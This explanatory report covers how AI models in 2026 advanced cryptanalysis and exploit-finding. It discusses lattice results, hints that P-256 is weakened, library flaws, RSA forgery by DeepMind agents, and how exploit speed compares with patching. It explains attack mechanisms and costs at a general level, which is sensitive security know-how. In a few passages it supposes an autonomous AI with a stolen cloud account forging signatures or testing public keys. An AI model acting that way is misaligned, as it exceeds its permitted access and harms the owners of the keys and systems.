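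Anthropic worked with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin on CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark that puts many ciphers in a common format so that others can test models on such problems. The July announcement gives no scores, but it makes the broader claim that in a single year, language models went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that years of expert review had missed. The HAWK result supports the second part of this claim.

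Steve Weis factored an 896-bit RSA number with Claude's help in September 2026, but this took no new method. It mainly showed that thousands of chips can still break a short key in ten days. By the usual formula for the number field sieve, the best published factoring method for numbers this large, a 2,048-bit key takes more than 30 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one. Breaking it on the same chips would take nearly a billion years.

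### The lattice papers of 30 November

By the end of November, the false rumours about RSA had been building for two weeks, and the cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed on its lattice results could say little. One of the people briefed, the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson, posted a hash, or short fingerprint, of the main paper's title, so that he could keep the title secret but later prove he had known it. Aaronson recounts that Michael DeBono recovered the title without breaking the hash function, by having two AI models guess plausible titles until one matched the hash.

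Anthropic then released four papers with results from an unreleased research version of Claude. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, the family that ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on. The algorithm is quasi-polynomial, so its running time grows somewhat faster than any fixed power of the problem size but far more slowly than an exponential.

CIRG, the cryptographers' review group, gives the attack's running time as n raised to the power poly(k) × log n, ignoring smaller factors. Here n is the size of each structured block in the lattice, k is the number of blocks, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use blocks of size 256. Since log₂ 256 is 8, the formula would give 256^8, or 2^64, if poly(k) were 1. If poly(k) were 16, the result would be 2^1024. CIRG optimised the attack as well as it could, partly with the help of AI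 models, and estimated that breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The best earlier attacks needed far fewer operations and were already impractical.

The attack's advantage also appears as n increases, but stronger versions of ML-KEM use more blocks and keep n at 256. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits, adds that all of NIST's lattice standards use sizes of 256, 512 or 1,024, while the new attack helps only at extremely large sizes. Aaronson later added that the computation it needs is also exponential in a polynomial of the number of blocks. In an update quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), he says the effect on real encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve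 that.

CIRG expects improvements soon, but it is hard to say how much they could achieve. The gap is far larger than the factor of more than 10^16, or about 2^53, that better mathematics saved on RSA-129. However, it comes from an exponent, so a small change to the formula could reduce the work enormously. In the toy formula, cutting the multiplier from 16 to 2 would reduce the work from 2^1,024 to 2^128. Nobody has published a comparable improvement to the real attack, which would also require a large quantum computer. Anyone with such a machine could break RSA and elliptic curves with far less computation, which is one reason CIRG advises organisations to keep moving to ML-KEM.

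The other three papers instead strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which lack the extra algebraic pattern. Anthropic also reported that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence in favour of unstructured lattices. The strength of evidence from a failed search depends on how hard the searchers tried, and CIRG asked AI companies to publish which systems they attacked, by what means and with how much effort.

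Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that no independent mathematicians had verified the proofs when the papers appeared, though Anthropic supplied versions in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A Lean check can show that the conclusion follows, but not that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper. By Anthropic's own account, only AI models had made that comparison.

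That gap is smaller than the one in an ordinary unreviewed preprint. In April 2024, Yilei Chen posted a quantum attack on lattice problems that alarmed cryptographers for eight days, until two readers found an error that he couldn't repair. Lean would catch an invalid step like that. A mismatch between the formal statement and the claim is subtler, and human experts will have to rule it out.

### The disclosures nobody has published

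The three US agencies behind the joint statement of 2 December were the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Beyond confirming that AI companies had disclosed discoveries about "some" cryptography in use, and denying "an immediate and widespread threat", they gave few details. They named no algorithm, company, key size or cost. They did write that they expect such AI capabilities to spread, including to criminals and hostile states, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for advanced AI.)

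In a *Wall Street Journal* story carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official has since said that the NSA's warning concerns a different discovery from the one in the lattice papers. The official would not say which companies had made it. The NSA's advice fits that account, because it tells operators of classified and military networks to move immediately to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which would be odd if the discovery had weakened those methods.

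Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, examined the NSA's advice for clues the day it appeared. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256 and Curve25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, and for a signature method that in practice uses a close relative of Curve25519, but it doesn't list RSA. Valsorda also argues that the attack must run on ordinary computers, because a quantum algorithm would not become a significant threat without progress on quantum machines, and the NSA mentions no such progress.

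The list itself is weak evidence. The NSA presents it as examples of methods that are not on its approved lists, and 256-bit curves were already absent. Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* notes that the agency dropped P-256 in 2015, and nobody has confirmed that an attack prompted the decision. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance never describes the listed methods as weakened.

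Where operators can't yet install post-quantum signatures, the NSA recommends 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap. It also accepts 2,048-bit RSA for some old systems, but not P-256, even though published estimates say that breaking P-256 takes more work (about 2^128 operations, against 2^112 for 2,048-bit RSA). That would make sense if P-256 had lost much of its strength, but also if a lot of old equipment can only handle RSA.

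Other hints have come from people who may know more. In an edit to a post of 3 December, Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, and he warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wrote in *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* that it understood there had been a substantial advance, using ordinary computers, against at least one widely deployed public-key system, though nobody had told it what the advance was. Its engineers are assuming that well-resourced states could now break such a system, which they call an "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets. Firefox will favour P-384 over the 256-bit curves wherever a website doesn't yet support post-quantum key agreement.

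Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, went further. After a briefing, he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Root.cz's *Cloudflare varuje před RSA a eliptickými křivkami, důkazy o prolomení ale chybí* notes that he did not describe what he had learned or say which systems were in danger. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advice and calls the upgrade a strategic priority rather than an emergency. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) collects these remarks and warns that some may be based only on public documents. Valsorda's analysis is based only on such documents. The hints about P-256 agree, but they could easily share a source, so they don't count as independent confirmations.

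NIST published a short statement late on 3 December. It said it was confident in its post-quantum standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the older methods. It did not name any affected algorithm.

Some of the mathematics needed to break encryption may already be public. In late October, researchers in Bochum posted a preprint that builds on the claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis and describes an attack on elliptic curves using ordinary computers. According to Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, the expected running time for a curve of b bits is 2 to the power O(b/(log b)^(1/4)). Whether this is faster than the existing method depends on an unknown constant in the exponent. For b = 256 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent is about 152 times that constant. If the constant is 1, the new method needs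 2^152 operations, more than the 2^128 the existing method needs. If it is about a half, breaking P-256 would take around 2^80 operations and P-384 around 2^118, which would explain why the NSA and Mozilla trust the larger curve for now. But the preprint gives no figure for P-256, no reviewer has approved it, and nobody has publicly recovered a private key with the method.

As of 4 December 2026, there is no public evidence that anyone can break 2,048-bit RSA, and no published attack on P-256 works in practice. There is fairly good reason to believe that an AI company has found something serious about a widely used public-key method, because the US government has confirmed a discovery and several organisations are spending money in response.

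If P-256 turns out to be breakable at a price governments can pay, signatures would be a bigger problem than key agreement. Martin reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, usually alongside an older method. The move to post-quantum signatures has barely started. In a test of 40 well-known websites that Xataka describes, 37 used post-quantum key agreement, none used post-quantum signatures, and 16 signed with P-256. Someone who worked out the private key behind one of those P-256 signatures could impersonate the website without triggering a warning in the visitor's browser.

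Keeping a new attack on encryption secret may not prevent its use for long. OpenAI and Anthropic both date the central step in their disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis to 16 October, and both say their models worked independently. If two companies' models can reach the same unexpected result at nearly the same time, a third company's model could plausibly rediscover an unpublished attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. Someone could also steal the attack from the company that found it.

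### What would settle it

AI has now done original cryptanalysis, but people who trust ordinary security can point out that every break with published details has hit something nobody depended on. HAWK was still a candidate, the AES and LEA attacks work only on shortened versions of those ciphers, and the lattice attack is too slow to run. The HAWK break also supports their case, because the competition existed to catch such flaws before anyone deployed the scheme.

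These results barely weaken the view that bypassing encryption is cheaper than breaking it. For $100,000, Mythos produced a better attack on a signature scheme that no one used. Its search of OpenBSD, which people do use, cost less than $20,000. An intruder choosing between the two would attack the software. An attack on P-256 would change that choice for most victims if it were cheap, but not if only a government could afford it.

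Since the summer, new evidence has most strengthened the case of those who distrust the mathematics of encryption. In July, Mythos was recombining known tools. By November, an unreleased model had produced a new kind of quantum algorithm, if the proofs hold. But no AI has publicly broken a deployed encryption method at its real key size.

Disclosing which method is affected, and how many operations and how much memory an attack needs at the key lengths in use, could settle much of the question of how serious a break is. If an attack on P-256 needs 2^110 operations, the break is theoretical and there are years to upgrade. If it needs 2^80, states could already be forging signatures. If it needs 2^60, a criminal with rented computers or an autonomous AI with a stolen cloud account could be forging them too.

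A company with a practical attack could prove it without publishing the method. It would announce the private key for a P-256 public key derived from an agreed random text, so that nobody could have known the private key in advance. Anyone could check the answer in well under a second. The absence of such a demonstration proves little, since a company might have good reasons to keep quiet, and an attack requiring 2^110 operations could not be demonstrated at full size. In those cases, the only option is the slower one that CIRG has asked for, in which the companies publish their analysis, including failed attacks, and other people check it.

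## Faulty cryptographic code, exposed keys and outdated algorithms

To protect data with encryption, people have to write the encryption method as a program, supply that program with unpredictable random numbers, keep its keys secret and replace the method when it becomes outdated. A mistake at any of these steps can let an intruder read encrypted data or impersonate its owner.

### Programming errors in cryptographic libraries

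Few programmers write their own encryption code. Most use a library, a shared collection of code, so one error in a popular library exposes everyone who relies on it. The best-known case is Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL library that became public in April 2014, when a large share of the world's web servers ran OpenSSL. A computer could check that a connection was still open by sending a short text and stating its length, and the server would send the text back. The faulty code didn't check that the stated length matched the actual text. Someone who sent one word and claimed it was 64,000 characters long got the word back, followed by almost 64,000 characters of whatever was stored next to it in the server's memory.

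That memory could contain passwords, other customers' data and the server's private key. Cloudflare at first doubted that private keys could leak this way, so it set up a vulnerable server and invited the public to try to steal its key. Someone recovered the key the same day. The flaw had been in OpenSSL for two years. Website owners had to install the fix and then replace their keys and certificates, because they couldn't tell what had already leaked.

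AI systems now find errors in cryptographic libraries. Anthropic reports that Mythos found vulnerabilities in several major ones, all of them mistakes in implementing sound algorithms. The company's July 2026 account doesn't name the libraries or say how many flaws there were, so it is hard to judge how serious they were. OpenSSL's flaws are easier to check, because its maintainers publish each one and credit the finder. In January 2026 they fixed twelve, and the security company AISLE said its AI system had found them all. So AI can still find errors in a library that experts have examined closely since Heartbleed, though most of the twelve were minor and the maintainers rated only one as high severity.

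### Predictable keys

An RSA private key depends on two large secret prime numbers, which have to be random, and the public key contains their product. For their 2012 paper *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, Nadia Heninger, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues tested how random these primes were in practice. They scanned the public internet, collected millions of public keys and looked for pairs that shared a prime.

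Finding a prime that two numbers share is easy even if factoring either number alone would be infeasible. With 143 and 187, for example, subtracting 143 from 187 leaves 44, and subtracting 44 from 143 three times leaves 11. Since 11 divides both numbers, it is the shared prime, and dividing by it gives the other primes, 13 and 17. The same procedure takes a fraction of a second on numbers hundreds of digits long. Heninger and her colleagues used a faster version on the whole collection and obtained the private keys of about 64,000 servers, or 0.5 percent of those that offered the kind of secure connection websites use.

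Most of the weak keys belonged to routers, firewalls and similar devices, which had generated them soon after first starting up, before collecting enough unpredictable data. As a result, two devices of the same model could generate the same first prime.

Primes that are random but too close together are also unsafe. For example, 10,403 is one less than 102 squared, so it equals 101 × 103, and anyone who starts searching near its square root will find the factors immediately. *Private key sieves for improved attacks on RSA* (2026) describes a faster search for such primes, but notes that well-chosen 2,048-bit keys remain almost impossible to factor with any available method. An autonomous AI could run both tests on every public key it came across with little computation and no mathematical talent, but keys made by good key-generation software would pass both.

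### Timing, unchecked certificates and stored keys

A program can also reveal secrets through how long it takes to run. In one old RSA format, a valid message starts with two fixed bytes, followed by random padding. If a server takes slightly longer to respond when the decrypted message has the right format, an attacker who times the response learns something about that message. *A Bleichenbacher bit-by-bit oracle attack from partial message knowledge* (2026) describes how an attacker can combine many such observations to work out the message without the key. Programmers prevent this by making the check take the same time whatever the result.

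New algorithms create new chances for implementation errors. In *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, Daniel J. Bernstein, the cryptographer who designed Curve25519, writes that ML-KEM's reference software needed three rounds of emergency patches for timing leaks. One group of leaks, KyberSlash, arose because the software divided secret numbers, and on some processors the time a division takes depends on the values. Most ML-KEM libraries needed patches for it.

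A chip's power use can also reveal its key, and researchers have extracted keys from smart cards this way since the late 1990s. Measuring power normally requires equipment on or near the chip, which an AI working through a network doesn't have, but the AI can time a server's responses from anywhere.

Certificates fail when software doesn't check them properly. In 2014, Apple found that one accidentally repeated line of code made iPhones and Macs skip checking a server's signature on some connections. An impostor could then pose as a user's bank, even though the encryption itself worked. Developers of apps and internal tools sometimes create the same weakness by switching off certificate checks for a test and forgetting to switch them back on.

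A web server needs its private key whenever it opens a new connection, so it usually keeps the key in a file and in memory, where an intruder who controls the server can copy it. Administrators also leave keys in backups and source code. Banks and software makers often keep valuable keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that signs data internally and never releases the key. An intruder can't copy a key from an HSM but can request signatures while they have access. Google DeepMind's work on RSA is relevant to whether an intruder could keep forging signatures after losing that access.

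### Cheaper attacks on 1,024-bit RSA

Multiplying two RSA signatures gives a valid signature on the product of the signed numbers, so someone who has the signatures on 2 and 3 can compute the signature on 6. Joux, Naccache and Thomé (2007), in *When e-th Roots Become Easier Than Factoring*, showed how an attacker could collect signatures on many chosen numbers and later combine them into a forgery, with less work than factoring the key. Real signature formats normally prevent this by adding padding, which makes nearly every product of signed numbers invalid.

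In September 2026, Heninger and other researchers from the University of California, San Diego, and the French institute Inria carried out such an attack on 1,024-bit RSA. They needed access to a service that signs numbers without padding. Some HSMs do this, and Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that the researchers tested Thales Luna models. Their calculations would have taken a single processor core 1,380 years. They wrote the code by hand and used no graphics chips. Heninger said that AI and graphics chips would "almost certainly" reduce the cost, according to Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026).

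Two DeepMind agents did so within two months. Antipov (2026) reports in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* that the agents, working with cryptographers from the same two institutions, repeated the calculation in less than four days and needed only 391 core-years. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 distributed experiments and fixed their own bugs, with up to 300,000 processor cores available. The saving came mainly from better code and organisation, since the algorithm and key were the same as in September. The agents used a software imitation of the signing device and a test problem known in advance, so this was not an attack on a system in use.

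The attack requires an intruder to get about four billion numbers signed before choosing what to forge. Even at 10,000 signatures a second, that takes five days, and anyone monitoring the device should notice.

DeepMind also found that padding protects less than people had assumed. Programs often calculate a hash themselves and send it to an HSM, which adds the padding and signs the result. The attack doesn't apply if the HSM calculates the hash itself. With a common padding format, the padding makes the attack no harder if the caller controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes in the block, but the most widely used hashes are only 32 bytes long. For those, DeepMind estimates that its new method needs 1,600 times less computation than the earlier algorithm, but nobody has run it at a realistic key size. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reported this work under a headline about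 cracking old encryption "in seconds", which nothing in the article supports.

Tom's Hardware gives the September team's estimates for different key lengths:

| RSA key | Factoring the key | Forging, with access to unpadded signing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 bits | 2^80 operations | 2^65 |
| 2,048 bits | 2^112 | 2^90 |
| 3,072 bits | 2^128 | 2^105 |
| 4,096 bits | 2^144 | 2^119 |

Going from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes forgery about 33 million times harder. If the agents' 391 core-years grew in proportion, one forgery would take 13 billion core-years. So 2,048-bit keys are safe from this attack in practice, though keys used by a service that signs without padding have lost much of their theoretical security margin. One such service is Privacy Pass, which Apple and Cloudflare use to let people pass a check without revealing who they are. Хакер reports that an attacker would need about 2^43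 of its tokens, roughly what Cloudflare handles in a day.

DeepMind's other result concerns factoring many keys together. Part of the work in the number field sieve doesn't depend on which key is under attack, so an attacker can do it once and reuse it for every key of the same length. *Batch NFS* (Bernstein and Lange, 2014) had already calculated large savings from this. According to Antipov, the agents' version would cut the computation for each further 1,024-bit key about thirtyfold, after preparation that takes about as much computation as breaking one key. At that rate, breaking a thousand keys would take as much computation as attacking 34 keys separately. This is a mathematical estimate for an algorithm that nobody has yet implemented.

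A factoring record gives some idea of what it costs to break an RSA key. In September 2026, Eric Lu of the company Cognition used AI coding agents to help factor RSA-260, an 862-bit number, at an estimated cost of $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. By the usual formula for the number field sieve, a 1,024-bit key takes roughly 80 times as much work, which would cost more than $30 million at the same prices, an amount a government could pay. A 2,048-bit key takes about a billion times as much work as a 1,024-bit key.

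Nobody has a full count of the 1,024-bit keys still in use. Companies that issue certificates for public websites stopped using them more than a decade ago under browser makers' rules. They are still used in email because they are permitted under DKIM, the standard that lets a receiving server check that a message came from the domain it names. Old smart cards and devices may support nothing longer. Antipov notes that NIST no longer allows anyone to create signatures with 1,024-bit keys but still allows systems to verify old signatures, so some systems still trust these keys. The forgery attack wouldn't work on an ordinary DKIM server, because the server calculates the hash itself. An attacker would have to factor the key, and stealing the password to someone's mailbox would be far easier.

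### Traffic recorded now and read later

An outdated algorithm can also endanger data that has already been sent. Someone who taps a cable can store the encrypted messages together with the public numbers that the two sides exchanged to agree on a key. If a method for breaking that exchange appears ten years later, the eavesdropper can work out the key and read everything. Modern connections delete the key after each session, but this doesn't prevent the attack, because the recorded numbers are enough to reconstruct the key.

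Quantum computers are the main reason to expect such a method. According to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, researchers estimated in 2012 that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take a billion qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and in 2019 that it would take 20 million. In May 2025, Craig Gidney of Google reduced the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. Jacobs notes in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* that existing machines had at most a few thousand. If an AI company really has found a practical attack on 256-bit elliptic curves using ordinary computers, recorded traffic that relied only on those curves could become readable much sooner.

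Organisations should decide how urgently to replace outdated encryption by how long their data has to stay secret. A password that changes next month will be of little use to an attacker in 2036, but a medical record or a diplomat's message may still be sensitive. Replacing signature algorithms is less urgent in this respect, because an attacker who forges a signature later can't use it to impersonate someone in a conversation that has already ended.

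### Hybrids and the dispute over ML-KEM alone

Most websites that use ML-KEM combine it with an elliptic-curve key exchange. The two sides carry out both exchanges and mix the results into one key, so an eavesdropper has to break both methods. The elliptic-curve part adds 32 bytes to a message that already carries a 1,184-byte ML-KEM key.

In June 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, was considering a document that would let secure web connections use ML-KEM alone. Bernstein objected on the cr.yp.to blog on 30 June, arguing that years of attacks have steadily lowered the estimated strength of lattices, on which ML-KEM is based. A 2010 paper estimated that breaking one lattice size would take about 2^150 operations, but later attacks showed that it would take far fewer. Bernstein also stresses software errors like KyberSlash.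 He wants to keep hybrid connections, which combine ML-KEM with an elliptic curve, as a precaution. If a timing leak reveals the ML-KEM secret in a hybrid connection, the eavesdropper still has to break the curve.

Bernstein was responding to a supporter of ML-KEM alone, who had written the day before that the risk wasn't severe. The supporter said that no known attack uses the structure of ML-KEM's lattices, at the sizes in use, to do better than attacks on lattices in general. The supporter also pointed to a proof that breaking a typical key is as hard as solving the hardest cases of a related problem. Bernstein answered that a February 2026 paper claimed to save a few bits by using that structure, and that nobody has made the proof work for lattices with fewer than 10,000 dimensions, while ML-KEM's have at most 1,024.

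His corrections are fair, but saving three bits, for instance, only cuts the attacker's work to an eighth, which still leaves the attack far out of reach. CIRG's later estimate for the November lattice attack also supports the view that ML-KEM is in no immediate danger. Bernstein's argument about software is harder to answer. A hybrid does require two pieces of cryptographic code, and a memory leak like Heartbleed in either could expose both secrets. But websites already run the elliptic-curve code, and even if someone breaks the curve, a hybrid connection is still about as strong as ML-KEM alone. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, one of the cryptographers who assessed the lattice papers, also recommends hybrids, according to The Free Press Journal.

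### What has moved and what will be hardest to replace

ML-KEM reached 70 percent of Cloudflare's browser traffic mostly because a few browser makers and Cloudflare could update both ends of millions of connections themselves. That figure doesn't cover company networks, email between servers or most equipment outside the web.

The US government has set deadlines for those owners. In December 2026, the NSA told operators of national security systems to list the public-key algorithms they use, move to the latest version of the protocol for secure web connections and decide what to do with equipment they can't patch. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for these systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms, The Free Press Journal reports. It also says an executive order moved the deadline for all federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. According to Matishak and Martin's more detailed account,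 the June order keeps 2035 as the final date but requires the most important systems to adopt post-quantum key agreement by 2030 and signatures by 2031. The 2030 date therefore probably applies only to part of the government.

These dates matter less for an organisation that can change algorithms quickly. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* argues that the ability to combine and switch methods will become more valuable, particularly in embedded systems, the small computers inside other equipment. That ability is also hardest to achieve in these systems. When such a device starts, it typically uses the manufacturer's public key to check the signature on its firmware, the built-in software that runs it. Manufacturers often store the key and the checking code in memory that can't be rewritten, which stops intruders from replacing them but also stops the manufacturer from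 replacing a broken algorithm. An attacker who can forge the signature can then install firmware that the device accepts as genuine.

A chip designed for P-256 signatures may have too little memory for post-quantum ones, even if its software can be updated. A signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for P-256. The NSA warned that buying equipment without post-quantum protection now could "require costly hardware replacement" later, according to Matishak and Martin. An electricity meter installed this year with a fixed P-256 key may still be in use in 2040, and if someone breaks P-256 before then, the utility will have to send a worker to replace the meter.

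## Can AI exploit software flaws faster than they are fixed?

Most software is easier to repair than an electricity meter with a fixed key. When its makers learn of a flaw, they can release a corrected version that protects anyone who installs it from that flaw. But users have to install it before an attacker exploits the flaw. AI has made both attackers and defenders faster, but at different stages.

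### From discovery to an installed fix

Someone who finds a flaw and wants it fixed reports it privately to the program's maintainers, who write a patch. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days or, if a patch comes out earlier, about 45 days after the patch (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The delay gives owners of affected systems time to install the patch, which each must do separately, often after testing that it doesn't break anything.

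An attacker can use a software flaw before a patch exists, as a zero-day, or wait for the patch and target machines that haven't installed it. Either way, the attacker needs a working exploit, which can be much harder to build than the flaw was to find. A machine's exposure window runs from when a working exploit exists until the fix is installed, so there is no window if the fix is installed first.

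AI has made the search for software flaws much faster. In July 2026 Adam Kues, a researcher at the security firm Searchlight Cyber, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to look for a way into WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites. According to CyberInsider, he gave the model a clean copy of the code and told it not to look at change logs. It found one flaw and later built a multi-stage exploit that let an outsider run code on the server, known as remote code execution (RCE). Kues spent $25, while the title of his account, Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026), gives the market price of such an attack.

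In May 2026 Google's threat researchers reported that a criminal group had probably used an AI model to write a zero-day exploit for a popular administration tool. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) lists the clues, including textbook-style comments in the code and an invented severity score. The exploit bypassed only the second login check, so the group still needed valid passwords. Google and the tool's maker dealt with the flaw before the group started its planned mass campaign.

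In AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says a demonstration exploit used to take a month or two to appear, and another month or two to reach the kits that criminals use. He says this now takes hours or days. That is one expert's estimate, but older data also show attacks coming sooner. In Mandiant's studies, the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. AI agents were still poor at writing exploits in 2023, so AI can't explain most of that fall.

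### Why a patch gives the flaw away

A patch has to change the faulty code, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see where the fault was. The fix for Heartbleed, for example, added a check on the stated length of a message, so a reader could infer that older versions would answer without checking the length. This comparison only requires reading the published changes if the software is open source, but takes more skill for commercial software because it means comparing two compiled programs. Schneier expected in April 2026 that AI would soon be able to find flaws in a shipped product without its source code.

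The WordPress case shows how little time site owners have to install a patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* dates the patch to Friday 17 July. Searchlight Cyber held back the details over the weekend so that owners could update. When it published them on Monday, two other teams had independently reproduced the whole attack, and the security company Patchstack was reporting real attacks.

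Maintainers can have other companies block known attacks before a patch is released. Keeping the patch secret wouldn't solve the problem, since nobody could install it. Cloudflare put filters in front of its customers' websites before PHP, the language WordPress is written in, patched two serious flaws in October 2026. The filters were working about nine hours before the flaws became public, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Such a filter protects many websites at once, but only against attack patterns its developers have anticipated.

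### Ten thousand machines

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 machines and every ten days patches half of those still unpatched. Many organisations are slower than this. Verizon's 2024 report found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. Its 2025 report found that the median time to fix flaws in equipment at the edge of the network was 32 days.

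If a working exploit appears 30 days after the patch, 1,250 of the machines are still vulnerable, compared with 9,330 if it appears after one day. Adding up the days that each machine spends exposed gives about 18,000 machine-days in the first case and 135,000 in the second. The organisation patches at the same pace in both cases, but the earlier exploit makes its exposure more than seven times as large.

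An attacker who needs only one foothold may do as well with 1,250 vulnerable machines as with 9,330. The difference matters more if the attacker can reach only a few of the machines from outside or wants to control as many as possible.

Real patching curves differ enormously. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) tracked websites for two weeks after the PHP patch of 21 October. On five networks where the hosting company updates PHP for its customers, 95.6 percent of the sites showed a fixed version after two days. On cloud servers whose owners have to install updates themselves, only 12.5 percent did. Applied to 10,000 machines, the measured rates compare with the invented one as follows:

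| Days after the patch | Unpatched, invented example | Unpatched, managed hosting | Unpatched, owner-run cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9,330 | not measured | not measured |
| 2 | 8,710 | 440 | 8,750 |
| 14 | 3,790 | 360 | 7,730 |
| 30 | 1,250 | not measured | not measured |

IPinfo's figures probably understate patching. The sample left out sites that already showed a fixed version on 22 October, and some systems install a fix without changing the version number they report. But these problems are unlikely to explain a gap this large, because most of the unpatched cloud sites had been running outdated versions before anyone announced the flaw.

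Faster exploits add the most risk for organisations like the one in the example, which patch steadily over several weeks and used to finish most of the work before an exploit appeared. They make less difference to the cloud owners. If those owners kept up their pace from the second day to the fourteenth, about 6,400 of their 10,000 machines would still be unpatched on day 30, so an exploit on day one could reach at most 57 percent more machines than one a month later. Managed hosts are nearly safe from any exploit that takes longer than two days to appear.

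System owners can move quickly when they have to. In October, Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting a certificate behind many American university websites. IPinfo found 568 of 643 university addresses still relying on it six days before the deadline, and 57 a week later. The universities faced a visible failure on a known date, but the owner of an unpatched server has less reason to hurry because it keeps working normally until someone attacks it.

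Many organisations also delay patches because a faulty one can stop the business. In November 2026, according to IPinfo, the US Director of National Intelligence said that patching had kept some systems from restarting during an outage of the NSA's internal network. Daniel weighs a 1 percent risk of breaking something against the risk of an attack costing $50 million. If a breakage costs $1 million, the patch has an expected cost of $10,000, so waiting is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of the attack by less than one in 5,000. A week of testing might well have met that condition when exploits took months, but the condition is much harder to meet when they take a day.

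### More flaws, but how many more attacks?

More than 17,000 new flaws appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database in each of October and November 2026, compared with a monthly average of about 4,000 in 2025. Attackers ignore most published flaws. The US agency CISA lists the flaws it has evidence of attackers using in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which held nearly 1,500 entries at the end of 2025. CISA added about 245 of them that year, compared with fewer than 200 in each of the previous two years.

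Daniel gives a higher figure. He says that attackers have historically exploited 5 or 6 percent of flaws and that nothing suggests the share is rising. If the share stayed constant as the number of flaws grew, exploited flaws would rise from about 220 a month in 2025 to more than 900 a month in the autumn of 2026. CISA added only about 20 a month to its list in 2025, so the result depends heavily on what counts as exploited. The share may also fall, since AI reports many flaws that are minor or are in software that can't be reached from the internet. An organisation deciding what to patch first would do better to start with CISA's list than with the 17,000 flaws.

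### What AI can find and what it can exploit

In 2024, AI was better at exploiting a known software flaw than at finding one. Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested language-model agents on 15 known flaws in websites, Python packages and similar software. An agent running on GPT-4 exploited 13 of them when given the public descriptions, but only one without the descriptions. Every other model they tried failed on all 15. The sample was small, but the experiment showed that a clear public description of a flaw could be enough for an AI to exploit it.

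A year later, in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seven teams' systems had to find and fix flaws in open-source programs without human help. They found 54 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted for the contest. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* calls these vulnerabilities new and says the systems found them in four hours of computing. DARPA reported that the systems patched 43 of them and also found 18 real flaws. A system had to show only that an input triggered the fault, which is much less than taking over the program. The result is good evidence that AI can repair code, but the contest didn't test what happens when thousands of owners have to install the repair.

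Project Glasswing has examined real software on a far larger scale. Besides giving partner companies access to Mythos, Anthropic uses its models to search open-source programs and publishes a running count of the results. By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source projects. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 6,009, or 94 percent, to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, 3,225 of them without outside review. It knew of 629 patches, about one for every eight reports.

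Some of these flaws affect encryption directly. The published list includes several in wolfSSL, a cryptographic library that billions of devices use. For one of them, Mythos built an exploit that forges certificates, which would let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers have patched that flaw.

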